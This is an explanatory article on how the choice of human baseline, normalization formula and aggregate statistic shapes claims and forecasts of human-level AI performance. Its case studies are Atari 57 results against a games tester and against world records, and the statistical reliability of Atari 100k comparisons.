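# How Benchmark Normalization and Aggregation Distort Forecasts of AI Capability Milestones

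## How a raw score becomes a claim about human level

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems with one another and with people. Comparisons with people often lead to the claim that a system "has reached human level" at video games, reading comprehension or programming. Forecasters estimate when the next milestone will arrive, and some companies and legislators have written rules that require action once a system reaches a stated capability.

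Turning a raw score into a claim about human level takes five steps. Someone chooses the tasks, chooses a human baseline (the score used to represent human performance), rescales the raw scores against that baseline, combines the rescaled scores into one number, and compares that number with a threshold. A forecast adds a sixth step by extending the trend in that number to predict when it will cross the threshold. Each step allows several defensible choices, and a different choice can change the claim even if the AI system stays the same. The cases below begin with Atari video games and forecasts about them, then cover language tests, the ARC-AGI puzzles, the time horizons that the evaluation group METR measures, indices built from many benchmarks, and the capability thresholds in company safety frameworks and in law.

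A chart in Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* is a typical result of turning raw scores into claims about human level. It plots the performance of each year's best model on eleven benchmarks as a percentage of the human baseline, which a single horizontal line marks at 100% for all eleven. On that chart, the models of 2025 had matched or passed people at classifying images and on a broad test of academic knowledge, but still fell short at operating a computer.

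### Which tasks and which people

The choice of tasks can decide whether people or a model ranks first. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) recomputed the leaderboard of SuperGLUE, a set of English language-understanding tests, replacing the ordinary average with other means, including the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores). People moved from third place back to first because the new means included two diagnostic tests that the leaderboard's eight-task average leaves out. On those two tests, people beat the best model, DeBERTa, by about ten and six points. An ordinary average over all ten tasks also puts people ahead, by 89.4 to 88.3, while a geometric mean over the original eight leaves DeBERTa ahead.

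The human baseline depends just as much on who sat the test. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the reference group is experts in the field, who average about 70% according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). For several SuperGLUE tasks, it is crowdworkers whom the benchmark's creators hired online. The Stanford chart represents both groups with the same line. Pay and recruitment matter too. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving abstract visual puzzles, cautions that its averages describe crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk working for the pay on offer, and might differ under other conditions.

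Proposals for a better baseline do not agree on the population either. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting what percentage of them a system outperforms. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) has ten members of the public try each of its game-like environments and uses the upper-median performer among those who finish a level as its baseline. Romero and colleagues want a baseline for the whole world's population, which nobody has tested, so they use language models to extrapolate from existing test samples. A system could easily score below the GPQA experts and above the typical adult on the same questions, so whether it counts as "human level" depends on which population is the baseline.

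### The normalization formula

Raw scores come in points, percentages or seconds, and nobody can average those directly. Normalization rescales them between two reference points. For agents that play Atari games the usual formula, as Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, give it, is

human-normalized score = (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

where the random score is what a player earns by acting at random. Random play therefore comes out at 0 and the human baseline at 1, or 100%. If random play earns 200 points, the human 1,200 and the agent 3,200, the agent's normalized score is 3,000 / 1,000 = 3, or 300%.

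Other projects keep the human reference point and change the lower one. If guessing gives 25% on a four-option test, experts get 70% and a model gets 60%, the formula above puts the model at 35/45, or 78% of human. Stanford's method divides by the human score without subtracting anything, which gives 86%. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* sets human performance at 0 and the first AI result at −100, so if the first system scored 40%, this model is at −33. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether the model has passed the experts, but it changes how close the model appears to be and, when several benchmarks are averaged, how much each one counts.

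The formula can produce extreme scores when the two reference points are close together. If the human in the example above had earned only 210 points against 200 for random play, the same agent's normalized score would be 300 times the human's. For this reason, *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well language models tune the settings of other machine-learning programs, limits every normalized score to between −1 and 1.

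The references need not be human. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same formula with two other AI models as its lower and upper references. The company switched to stronger models for the upper reference during development, and it warns that aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they use the same set of references. This also applies to human references. If a benchmark's maintainers recruit better players, a score of 90% no longer represents the same level of performance as it did the year before.

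### Two systems on five tasks

Aggregation combines many scores into one. Most projects normalize scores before aggregating them, but some reverse the order. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise on the Rosetta* starts with a combined capability index and adds human scores later, because a capability of "2.54" means little by itself. Four summaries are common in work on normalized scores. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of tasks, and the median is the middle score when they are ranked. The capped mean is the average after scores above 1 are lowered to 1 and negative scores are raised to 0. The fourth summary is the number of tasks on which the system beats the human baseline.

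An invented example shows how much the mean, median and capped mean can differ. On five tasks, in multiples of the human baseline, system X scores 20, 3, 1.2, 0.4 and 0, and system Y scores 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.05 and 1.01. X's mean is 24.6 / 5 = 4.92, and Y's is 5.66 / 5 = 1.13. The medians are 1.2 for X and 1.1 for Y. Capping each score at 1 gives X scores of 1, 1, 1, 0.4 and 0, which average 0.68, while Y averages 1. The right half of the table repeats the calculation with a human baseline ten times higher on every task and random play at zero, which divides every score by ten.

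| | X | Y | X, higher baseline | Y, higher baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.92 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Median | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Capped mean | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Tasks above human | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

With the original baseline, X scores higher on the mean and median, while Y scores higher on the capped mean and on tasks above human level. Four-fifths of X's total comes from a single task, without which its mean would be 1.15, about level with Y's. The median is not affected by such outliers, but Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that a system can score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing it. X's two failures, for example, do not affect its median of 1.2. The capped mean does reflect those failures, but it discards all information about performance above the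 human baseline. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) criticizes it for this reason, since a capped score of 100% shows that a system passed the human baseline but not by how much.

With the higher baseline, Y drops from above human level on all five tasks to above it on none, while X stays above it on one. X now leads on all four measures. Y's results are more sensitive to the baseline because all five of its scores were only slightly above the original one. Raising the baseline by 31%, rather than tenfold, would have been enough to put them all below it.

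X keeps its lead on mean and median only because every baseline moved by the same factor. If instead only the human score on the fifth task drops to a twentieth of its old value, Y's normalized score on that task rises from 1.01 to 20.2, X's stays at zero, and Y now has the higher mean, 4.97 against 4.92. Computer architects encountered this problem in the 1980s when comparing processors. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of normalized results leads to mistaken conclusions and recommended the geometric mean. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, explains that the baselines in a geometric mean multiply into one common factor, which cancels when two systems face the same baselines, so changing them cannot change the ranking.

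The geometric mean has its own trouble with zeros. X's is 0 however well it does on the other four tasks. Fourati (2025) ran into this in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which uses ten ability scores that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had published for OpenAI's GPT-5. The scores have an arithmetic mean of 58%, but the one for storing long-term memories is zero. Fourati replaced that zero with one in a million and got a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing it with 1% would have given roughly 40%. Fourati's preferred measure, which averages over a range of means from lenient to strict, is 24%. The argument for the stricter figures is that a strong memory for facts cannot make up for an inability to learn new ones, and that seems right for a claim about *general* intelligence. But the geometric mean is a poor basis for saying how far there is to go, because it can more than double depending on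 the value chosen to replace a zero.

### How good, how sure, and whether it crossed

Much of the disagreement about X and Y goes away once the question is specific. Measuring how good a system is requires a score that keeps rising above the human baseline, such as the uncapped score on each task or the system's rank among people who took the same test. Whether the system has crossed a stated threshold is a yes-or-no question. Y's capped mean of 1.0 answers it, because a capped mean can reach 1.0 only if every task is at or above the baseline. X's mean of 4.92 does not, because it is nearly five times the human baseline even though X scores below humans on two of the five tasks.

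None of the four summaries shows how uncertain the result is. That requires a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. The interval matters most for claims of the form "above human on every task", because a single result below the baseline makes them false. A system with an independent 99% chance of beating the baseline on each of fifty tasks has only about a 60% chance of beating it on all fifty in the same test.

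Running the system more often narrows that kind of uncertainty but does not correct errors in the baseline. If the human score behind Y's fifth task is 2% too low, Y's true result there is 0.99, and extra runs would not reveal the error. Reflection AI states that its confidence intervals treat the reference scores as fixed and so exclude any uncertainty in them. Most benchmarks with human references are in a worse position. Romero and colleagues cite reviews that found small convenience samples and no reporting of uncertainty on the human side. Burnell and colleagues add two sources of error in the tests themselves: badly designed tasks, and tasks that do not isolate the ability they are supposed to measure. As a demanding standard, they also prefer the 99th percentile of their human sample to its best performer, because it is hard to put an interval around a maximum.

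### From a threshold to a date

A forecaster who extends a trend to a threshold inherits all of these choices, usually without noticing. How much a choice shifts the forecast depends on the speed of progress. If a score doubles every *d* months, a baseline *k* times higher delays the crossing by *d* × log₂(*k*) months. A baseline ten times higher therefore takes 3.3 more doublings to reach. At one doubling a year, that adds more than three years, enough to ruin a forecast. At one doubling every four months, it adds about thirteen months, and misjudging the rate of progress would probably be the larger mistake.

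No such conversion exists for the choice of summary, because different summaries can follow different trends. Suppose X's score on the first task doubles next year, from 20 to 40, and its other scores stay the same. Its mean rises from 4.92 to 8.92, but its capped mean and its count of tasks above human level don't change. Anyone who used the rising mean to forecast when X will exceed human level on all five tasks would be extrapolating from progress on a task where it already does. That date depends on the fourth task, where X's score must slightly more than double, and the fifth, where its score is zero and doubling would leave it at zero.

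The capped mean creates a different problem, because a straight line fitted to its early rise can give too early a date. Each task stops raising the mean once its score reaches 1, so the mean can rise steeply while the easy tasks improve, then flatten when only the hard ones remain.

The wording of a forecast therefore matters as much as the trend behind it. Resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a forecast event has happened, have to specify the tasks, the baseline and how scores are combined. Both X and Y already meet the criterion "mean score above human". Only Y meets "above human on all five tasks", and under the tenfold baseline it would need to improve almost tenfold on its weakest task to meet that criterion again. The same is true of triggers, the capability levels at which a policy or law requires action. A rule based on the mean would apply to both systems,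 while a rule based on every task would not apply to X, even though X is twenty times better than the human baseline on one of them.

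## Atari 57: which human, and which average

In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program receives the screen image and the score, and chooses which buttons to press. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons why the games suit tests of general competence: they vary enough to demand several skills, people find them challenging, and their designers had no stake in AI research. Most published results cover the same 57 games, known as Atari 57. The agents in this section use reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error to raise the score. Researchers usually keep the same settings for all 57 games but train the agent separately on each.

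### The games tester

DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network) drew wide attention to the benchmark in 2015, when it learned 49 of the games from the screen and the score alone. The human baseline came from one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played episodes (single plays of a game) of at most five minutes. *From Pixels to Actions*, Google Research's summary for the public, reports that DQN performed at more than 75% of the tester's level in more than half of the games. For this first famous claim of human-level play on Atari, DeepMind set the threshold at 75% of the tester's normalized score, which DQN reached in 29 of the 49 games (59%).

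Later papers kept the tester as the reference but describe that person differently. Google's summary calls the tester a "professional". *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes the same baseline as a beginner's. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) labels the column of human scores "Average Human". The first two descriptions are compatible, since the tester played games for a living but had spent only two hours on each Atari game. "Average" has the least support, because nobody averaged scores over a sample of players.

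Human scores also differ from one paper to another. For Krull, Fan and colleagues list a human score of 2,666 points, while *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists 2,109. Both list 1,598 for random play. The gap between random and human play is therefore 1,068 points in the first table and 511 in the second, so switching from the first to the second roughly doubles an agent's normalized score on Krull. For LBC, the agent Fan and colleagues built, changing only Krull's human score would add about 1,060 percentage points to the mean over all 57 games.

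### Agent57 against MuZero

In 2020 DeepMind announced that Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on every game. Badia and colleagues compared it with several of the company's earlier agents. MuZero plans ahead using a learned model of the game. NGU (Never Give Up) gets an extra internal reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. R2D2 is a more conventional agent with a memory, and its "bandit" variant adds Agent57's method of adjusting how much distant rewards count.

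| | MuZero | R2D2 (bandit) | R2D2 | NGU | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 5,462% | 4,622% | 3,422% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 2,358% | 1,936% | 1,360% | 1,933% |
| Capped mean | 89.9% | 96.9% | 94.3% | 95.1% | 100% |
| Games above human | 51 | 54 | 52 | 51 | 57 |
| 5th percentile | 0.03% | 93% | 50% | 64% | 117% |

MuZero ranks first on the mean and median but last on the capped mean. Agent57 ranks first on the capped mean, third on the mean and fourth on the median. The 5th percentile, roughly the score in an agent's third-worst game, shows why. MuZero's is 0.03%, from Venture, where it averaged less than half a point and the human tester scored 1,187.5.

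Fan and colleagues' paper gives MuZero's score in each game, which is enough to calculate its capped mean. MuZero scored below the human tester in six games: 0% in Montezuma's Revenge, 0.03% in Venture, 3.4% in Pitfall, 22% in Private Eye, −11% in Solaris and −101% in Skiing. The cap raises the two negative scores to zero and lowers the scores in the other 51 games to 100%. The capped scores total 5,125%, so their mean across the 57 games is 89.9%.

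Those six failures barely affect the uncapped mean. If MuZero had matched the tester in all six games, its mean would have risen by only 12 percentage points, from about 5,000%. A research team can raise the mean far more by improving the agent's score in a game it already plays well.

MuZero's lead over R2D2 (bandit) may also come from an arithmetic error. Badia and colleagues give MuZero 27,469% in Beam Rider, but the raw scores in Fan and colleagues' paper (454,994 for MuZero, 16,927 for the human and 364 for random play) work out to 2,745%, a tenth as much. If the larger figure went into MuZero's mean, it added about 434 percentage points. Fan and colleagues calculate a mean of 4,995% for MuZero and a median of 2,041%. MuZero still beats Agent57 on both measures with these figures, but R2D2 (bandit) would beat MuZero on both, assuming its own figures are correct. The most important finding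 doesn't change, because MuZero's capped mean is the same whichever paper's figures are used.

Badia and colleagues' median for MuZero, 2,381.51%, is its human-normalized score in Seaquest, where it scored 999,977 points. Agent57's median, 1,933.49%, is its normalized score in Yars' Revenge, where it scored 998,532. These raw scores are almost identical, and both are just under a million, where many of the best scores in Fan and colleagues' tables stop. The medians differ by 448 percentage points mainly because the human tester scored 42,055 in Seaquest and 54,577 in Yars' Revenge. The order of the medians is still somewhat informative, because MuZero has more games above 2,000% than Agent57.

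### How high a score can go

In Skiing the player steers downhill through gates as fast as possible, and each missed gate costs five seconds. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. Random play earns −17,098.1, the tester earned −4,336.9, and Badia and colleagues give the best possible score as −3,272. Perfect play therefore comes to

(−3,272 + 17,098.1) / (−4,336.9 + 17,098.1) = 13,826.1 / 12,761.2 = 1.083

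or about 108% of the human baseline. Pong has a similar ceiling, because a perfect 21–0 win comes to 118%. At the other end is James Bond, where the tester scored 303 points and LBC scored 623,300, or 227,638%.

A mean over 57 games adds these percentages as if they measured the same thing. James Bond contributes 3,994 points to LBC's mean of 10,078%, about 40% of the total, and without that game the mean is 6,193%. Skiing can contribute at most 2 points, even with perfect play. LBC scored 999,999 in both Phoenix and Video Pinball, but that score becomes 15,418% in Phoenix and 5,660% in Video Pinball because the human tester scored higher in Video Pinball.

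Skiing was also the last game in which Agent57 passed the tester, after 78 billion frames of training. (A frame is one screen image, and the console shows 60 a second.) Its margin was 134 points, for a normalized score of 101%. That is a small margin for a claim about all 57 games, and Badia and colleagues' reporting rule favoured the agent. They averaged six training runs on each game and reported the highest value that average reached during training. Machado and colleagues had warned in 2017 that the best score seen during training overestimates an agent's best performance because it picks out lucky moments, and had recommended a second, independent evaluation. Badia and colleagues also reported that Agent57's results in Skiing varied a lot, which makes a lucky peak more likely.

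A later agent, MEME, removed most of the doubt about whether an agent could beat the tester on all 57 games. Introduced in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), it did so within 390 million frames, one two-hundredth of what Agent57 had needed. Fan and colleagues list its Skiing score after a billion frames as −3,273, almost exactly the optimum. The count of 57 therefore no longer depends on a 134-point margin in Skiing, though it still depends on using this tester's scores as the human baseline.

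### World records as the baseline

Toromanoff and colleagues took the highest human scores they could find on Twin Galaxies, a video-game records website, and normalized them with the usual formula, which sets the tester's score at 100%. Records existed for 58 of the 61 games they used. The median record was about 4,400% and the mean 99,300%. They compared these with the published scores of Rainbow, which combines DQN with six later improvements and which they regarded as the state of the art. Rainbow's median was about 200% and its mean about 800%. Judged by the medians, Rainbow seemed to play twice as well as people, but the tester stood for people in that comparison, and the record holders played more than forty times as well as the tester.

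Replacing the tester's score in the formula with the world record gives a record-normalized score. On this scale, the same raw scores that gave 200% give Rainbow a median of 4.2% and a mean of 24.1%, and Rainbow beats the record in two games. In at least half the games, it covered less than a twentieth of the distance from random play to the world record.

The two medians differ by a factor of 48, which is large even for a fast-moving field. The median agent score on the tester's scale rose from about 200% for Rainbow in late 2017 to 2,041% for MuZero in late 2019, doubling every seven or eight months. At that pace, an agent would reach a baseline 48 times higher about three and a half years later. A forecaster in 2019 who extended the trend might also have expected an agent's median to match the record holders' 4,400% by mid-2020.

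### The rules of play

The human score is only one of the settings that differ between Atari papers. The console has no source of random numbers, so the same sequence of button presses always leads to the same result. An agent can exploit this by memorizing a good sequence without learning to react to the screen. Machado and colleagues showed how far memorizing can go with a program called the Brute, which stores the sequences it has tried and repeats the best one, with occasional random changes. In Asterix the Brute averaged 6,909 points, about twice DQN's 3,501.

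They then introduced sticky actions. At each step there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous button press instead of using the new one, so a memorized sequence soon goes wrong. The Brute's average in Asterix fell to 308, while DQN's slipped to 3,123. In Space Invaders the Brute's average dropped from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's barely changed, from 673 to 687. Across the five games tested, only the Brute lost most of its score. Sticky actions seem to penalize memorizing without making the games much harder for an agent that responds to the screen.

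Another setting is when a training episode ends. Many Atari games give the player several lives, but DQN's designers ended each training episode when the agent lost its first one. That gives the agent a hint, specific to such games, that dying is bad. Toromanoff and colleagues consider this an unfair advantage over agents that train without it. Machado and colleagues are less sure that it helps, and cite earlier work in which it made an agent worse. Both papers recommend ending an episode only when the game is over, and giving the agent all 18 joystick actions rather than only those that have an effect in the game.

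To measure the combined effect, Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under these rules and kept the 30-minute limit from its original evaluation. Its median on the world-record scale fell from 4.20% to 2.61%, and it beat one record instead of two. The drop of 1.59 percentage points is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and DQN when both follow the same rules. Part of the drop may come from the team's use of its own Rainbow code, and part from chance, since most games had only one training run. But on the 14 games with five runs, the median varied by only about 0.2 points from run to run, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

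Time limits have a less uniform effect. In an easy game such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies and its score grows steadily, so a 30-minute episode brings about six times as many points as a 5-minute one. DeepMind stopped the original human tester after five minutes, but many later papers let agents play for thirty, so an agent that only matched the tester's pace in a game like Atlantis would score near 600%. The effect is smaller across the full set of games. Rainbow's median on the record scale was 2.35% with a 5-minute limit, 2.61% with 30 minutes and 2.83% with no limit. Its mean rose more, from 14.9% to 24.5%, and it went from beating no records to beating three.

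Toromanoff and colleagues combined these rules in a standard called SABER, which requires sticky actions, no signal for lost lives, all 18 actions and no practical time limit. Episodes end after five minutes without any reward, because some games otherwise get stuck forever. Other emulator faults can also distort scores. In Asterix, for example, the score drops by a million points when the agent reaches a million, so a nearly perfect player can score lower than a mediocre one.

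These rules affect a forecast much less than the choice of human does. At the pace of progress between Rainbow and MuZero, a fall from 4.20% to 2.61% is equivalent to a delay of about five months, while switching from the tester to the record holders is equivalent to a delay of three and a half years.

### Records broken since 2020

Jiajun Fan and co-authors produced most of the later work on world records. *GDI* (2021) repeats SABER's objection that it is misleading to claim superhuman play from a comparison with the tester. Fan's *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) gives a record for each of the 57 games and proposes counting how many an agent beats. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, the later version of *GDI*, defines this count as the number of games with a record-normalized score of at least 100%. The best agent in that paper beat 22 records after 200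 million frames. In 2023, LBC beat 24 after a billion frames.

LBC's results also show that a count of records reveals little about an agent's weak games. The table compares LBC with the three DeepMind agents, using the per-game scores in Fan and colleagues' paper.

| | MuZero (2019) | Agent57 (2020) | MEME (2022) | LBC (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training frames per game | 20 billion | 100 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
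| Mean | 4,995% | 4,762% | 4,081% | 10,078% |
| Median | 2,041% | 1,933% | 1,225% | 1,666% |
| Capped mean | 89.9% | 100% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Games above the tester | 51 | 57 | 57 | 51 |
| Lowest result | −101% (Skiing) | 101% (Skiing) | 108% (Skiing) | 3% (Pitfall) |

With equal amounts of training, LBC's mean score is two and a half times MEME's. But in six games, LBC scores lower than a person with two hours of practice. These include Pitfall, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need hundreds of correct moves before it scores any points. The evidence that an agent can beat the best humans at some games is stronger for LBC, but MEME has much stronger evidence of playing all of them competently.

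The count of 24 does not fully follow SABER's rules. Fan and colleagues trained without sticky actions, which may have helped their agent. They also ended episodes after 30 minutes, which must have hurt it in any game where the record took hours. They avoided the favourable rule that Badia and colleagues had used, and noted that reporting the maximum over training would have raised LBC's median from 1,666% to 1,934%, just above Agent57's. That lead probably means very little, because LBC's result in Yars' Revenge is also 1,934%, so the two medians may well be scores of 998,970 and 998,532 points in that one game.

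The median also stopped rising after 2019. All three later agents in the table have lower medians than MuZero. MEME and LBC trained on a twentieth of MuZero's frames because researchers had turned to learning faster, so the lower medians don't show that the field went backwards. Score ceilings also limited further gains, since an agent that plays Pong perfectly or reaches a million points in Seaquest can't raise its normalized score in that game. A forecaster who extended the 2017–2019 trend would have been wrong for both reasons, and couldn't have seen either one in the median itself.

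*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that no agent had reached 80% of the world records on average by August 2025. It gives LBC a SABER mean of 76.67%, much closer to the record holders than Rainbow's 24.5%, but a mean lets games above the record offset games far below it. LBC beat 24 of the 57 records and remained below the other 33, so its median must also be below 100%.

Research has since adopted much of Machado and colleagues' advice but kept the same human baseline. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (October 2026) tests an agent called Wayfarer on ten hard games that Badia and colleagues had singled out, with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no signal for lost lives. It reports four summaries of human-normalized scores, all with confidence intervals.

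Vision-language models, which are general-purpose systems that handle images and text, still trail specialized agents on these games. *AtariBench* (November 2026) found that agents trained on a single game ranked first in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. Its episodes last only 30 seconds, so it shows little about long games such as Montezuma's Revenge. The Atari results of 2020 came from programs that practised one game at a time, and today's general models do not automatically match them.

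### Which human is fair

Badia and colleagues cite SABER's objection but reply that the tester's score still marks "reasonable performance" across the 57 games. This is a good answer for their purpose. They wanted an agent that fails at none of the games, and a modest human score separates games the agent has learned to play from games in which it acts at random. That scale clearly shows MuZero's six failures. Agent57 and MEME have none, and measuring them against world records instead would not diminish that achievement.

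The reply doesn't support the word "superhuman", which most readers take to mean better than the best people. People would not call a chess or Go program superhuman for beating someone who had learned the rules that afternoon. A claim that names its reference, such as "above a tester with two hours of practice on all 57 games", avoids the problem.

One objection to world records is that they come from specialists who play for hours at a stretch. A player who keeps going for several hours can collect points that nobody could collect in 30 minutes, so a record partly measures endurance. SABER deals with this by removing the agent's time limit as well. Specialists also practice a great deal, but in this respect a record holder is a closer match for these agents than the tester is. Machado and colleagues calculate that the standard 200 million frames are about 38 days of continuous play. At the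 same rate, Agent57's 78 billion frames in Skiing come to roughly 41 years.

A better reason for caution is that a record is the single best result from an unknown number of attempts. Thousands of people may have competed for the record in a popular game and only a handful in an obscure one, so 100% represents different levels of skill in different games. Records also change over time and depend on who compiles them. Toromanoff and colleagues put the mean record at 99,300% of the tester's score, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* puts it at 123,000%. A sample of experienced players given equal time on each game would be a steadier reference than a single tester or a list of records.

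The date of "human-level Atari" depends heavily on which of these people's scores is the baseline. Agents reached 75% of the tester's score on most games in 2015 and 100% on all 57 in 2020. Whether the 2020 result settled people's forecasts depends on how they had worded them. By August 2025, agents had still not matched the world record on every game. They improved greatly over that decade on any baseline. LBC's mean on the record scale is three times Rainbow's, and MEME needed one two-hundredth of Agent57's training. But none of these thresholds tests whether an agent can learn as quickly as a person. That requires giving the agent about two hours of play, as the tester had, which a smaller benchmark called Atari 100k does.

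## Atari 100k: conclusions drawn from a few training runs

Atari 100k gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games, which is two to three hours of play. The human baseline is still DeepMind's games tester, who had practised for about as long.

Training an agent twice on the same game rarely gives the same score. Each run starts from different random settings in the neural network, then learns from whatever experience its own early moves produce. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare these two sources of variation to nature and nurture in laboratory rats. Fixing the "seed" that starts the random-number generator doesn't remove the problem. Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm 100 times, then repeated the runs with the same 100 seeds, and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because graphics processors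 (GPUs) are not fully deterministic.

Most papers on Atari 100k before 2021 nevertheless relied on three or five runs, and a few on 10 or 20.

### Ten identical runs

Researchers had evidence that a few training runs can mislead before Atari 100k existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm called TRPO ten times to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016). At the time, it was not unusual for a paper to average fewer than five runs, or to report only the best few.

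Scores also depended on the code used. Three published implementations of TRPO, each run five times with the same settings, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on HalfCheetah.

Henderson and colleagues recommended more runs, significance tests and confidence intervals. Their own intervals show how little five runs can establish. They compared the algorithms DDPG and ACKTR on HalfCheetah, where DDPG averaged 5,037 points (95% interval 3,664 to 6,574) and ACKTR averaged 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131). DDPG's average was about 30% higher, but the intervals overlapped. A follow-up, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), treated the number of runs as something to calculate before the experiment, based on the size of the difference a team hopes to detect.

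### One hundred runs of each algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of small samples on Atari 100k. They trained five influential algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on all 26 games. Including a variant of DrQ and a second batch of runs for DER, this took 18,200 training sessions and 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time. They then simulated the small studies in the literature by drawing a few of the 100 runs at random, taking the median score across games, and repeating this 100,000 times. The spread of these medians shows how much a team's published score for the same algorithm could have varied by chance.

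The spread in median scores across resampled runs was wide enough to cast doubt on published rankings. For example, OTR's reported median was higher than DER's, but the resampled results suggest that DER may be better. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reliable median requires 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough.

They also checked how many runs it takes to detect an improvement by comparing SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. When they compared medians, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% one. When they left the copy's scores unchanged, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%.

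The median is also biased, meaning that the average result of many small studies differs from the result of unlimited runs. Suppose an agent plays three games and always scores 0.2 on the first and 0.3 on the second, where 1 is the human baseline. On the third it scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its true average there is 0.5 and the true median across the games is 0.3. A study with one run per game gets a median of 0.3 if the third game goes well and 0.2 if it goes badly, which averages to 0.25. With two runs per game, the average is 0.275. Pooling the medians of a thousand one-run studies would therefore give a very precise estimate of 0.25 instead of the true 0.3.

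SPR's expected median with five runs differs from its expected median with 100 runs by 0.03. This bias is more than a third of SPR's average gain over the DrQ variant, which was 0.08. Comparing algorithms doesn't cancel out the bias, because its size and direction depend on the algorithm.

CURL's reported lead over DER came from a different way of scoring, so more runs would not have corrected it. CURL's developers tested their agent ten times during training and reported the highest result. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it came out far above CURL's published figures. DER was also clearly better when they scored both agents at the end of training, with 100 runs each. For another algorithm, SUNRISE, the developers had tried eight settings on each game and kept the best. Agarwal and colleagues gave DER eight dummy settings that had no effect, kept the best result for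 each game, and reproduced much of SUNRISE's reported advantage. Badia and colleagues' reporting rule for Agent57 was a milder version of the same practice.

### Getting more from ten runs

Hardly any team has enough compute for 100 runs, since even five runs on the full set of Atari games take more than 1,000 GPU-days. Agarwal and colleagues therefore proposed several ways to report results from three to ten runs more honestly, and released software called *rliable* that implements them.

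The confidence intervals come from a stratified bootstrap. For an agent with ten runs on each of 26 games, a program randomly draws ten scores from each game's ten with replacement, so some scores appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the summary from the 260 drawn scores and repeats the procedure 50,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Combining games reduces the number of runs needed per game. An interval for one game needs at least 20 to 30 runs before it contains the true value about as often as it should, while an interval for all 26 games together needs five to ten runs per game. With three runs per game, the combined interval is still too narrow.

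This interval reflects only the variation between training runs on these particular games. Resampling the games as well estimates how much the result would change with a different set, and it produces much wider intervals. Agarwal and colleagues had only one run per game for MuZero, so they could resample only the games. A forecaster who treats Atari as a sample of what agents can do in general needs the wider interval, but most papers report the narrower one.

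To replace the mean and median, they recommend the interquartile mean (IQM). In the example above, this means sorting all 260 scores, discarding the lowest 65 and the highest 65, and averaging the other 130. A very high score on one game can't dominate the IQM as it can the mean, and the IQM varies less by chance than the median because it uses half of the scores. The IQM also has much less bias. Going from three runs to 100 changes SPR's expected median by 0.05 and its expected IQM by 0.006.

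An invented example shows how the IQM relates to the paper's other measures. Two agents each have two runs per game on four games, scored in multiples of the human baseline.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 4.0, 3.0 | 1.5, 1.3 |
| Game 2 | 1.4, 1.2 | 1.1, 0.9 |
| Game 3 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.7 |
| Game 4 | 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.5 |
| Mean | 1.38 | 0.95 |
| IQM | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Scores above human | 50% | 38% |
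| Optimality gap | 0.33 | 0.16 |

The share of scores above human is one point on a performance profile, a curve that gives the share of all scores above each threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, A's curve is at 75% and B's is at 100%, but at a threshold of 2, A's is at 25% and B's is at zero. The curves cross, so neither agent is better at every level. Agarwal and colleagues also found crossing curves for real agents on the full Atari benchmark, where an agent called IQN seemed better than Rainbow above twice the human score and worse below it.

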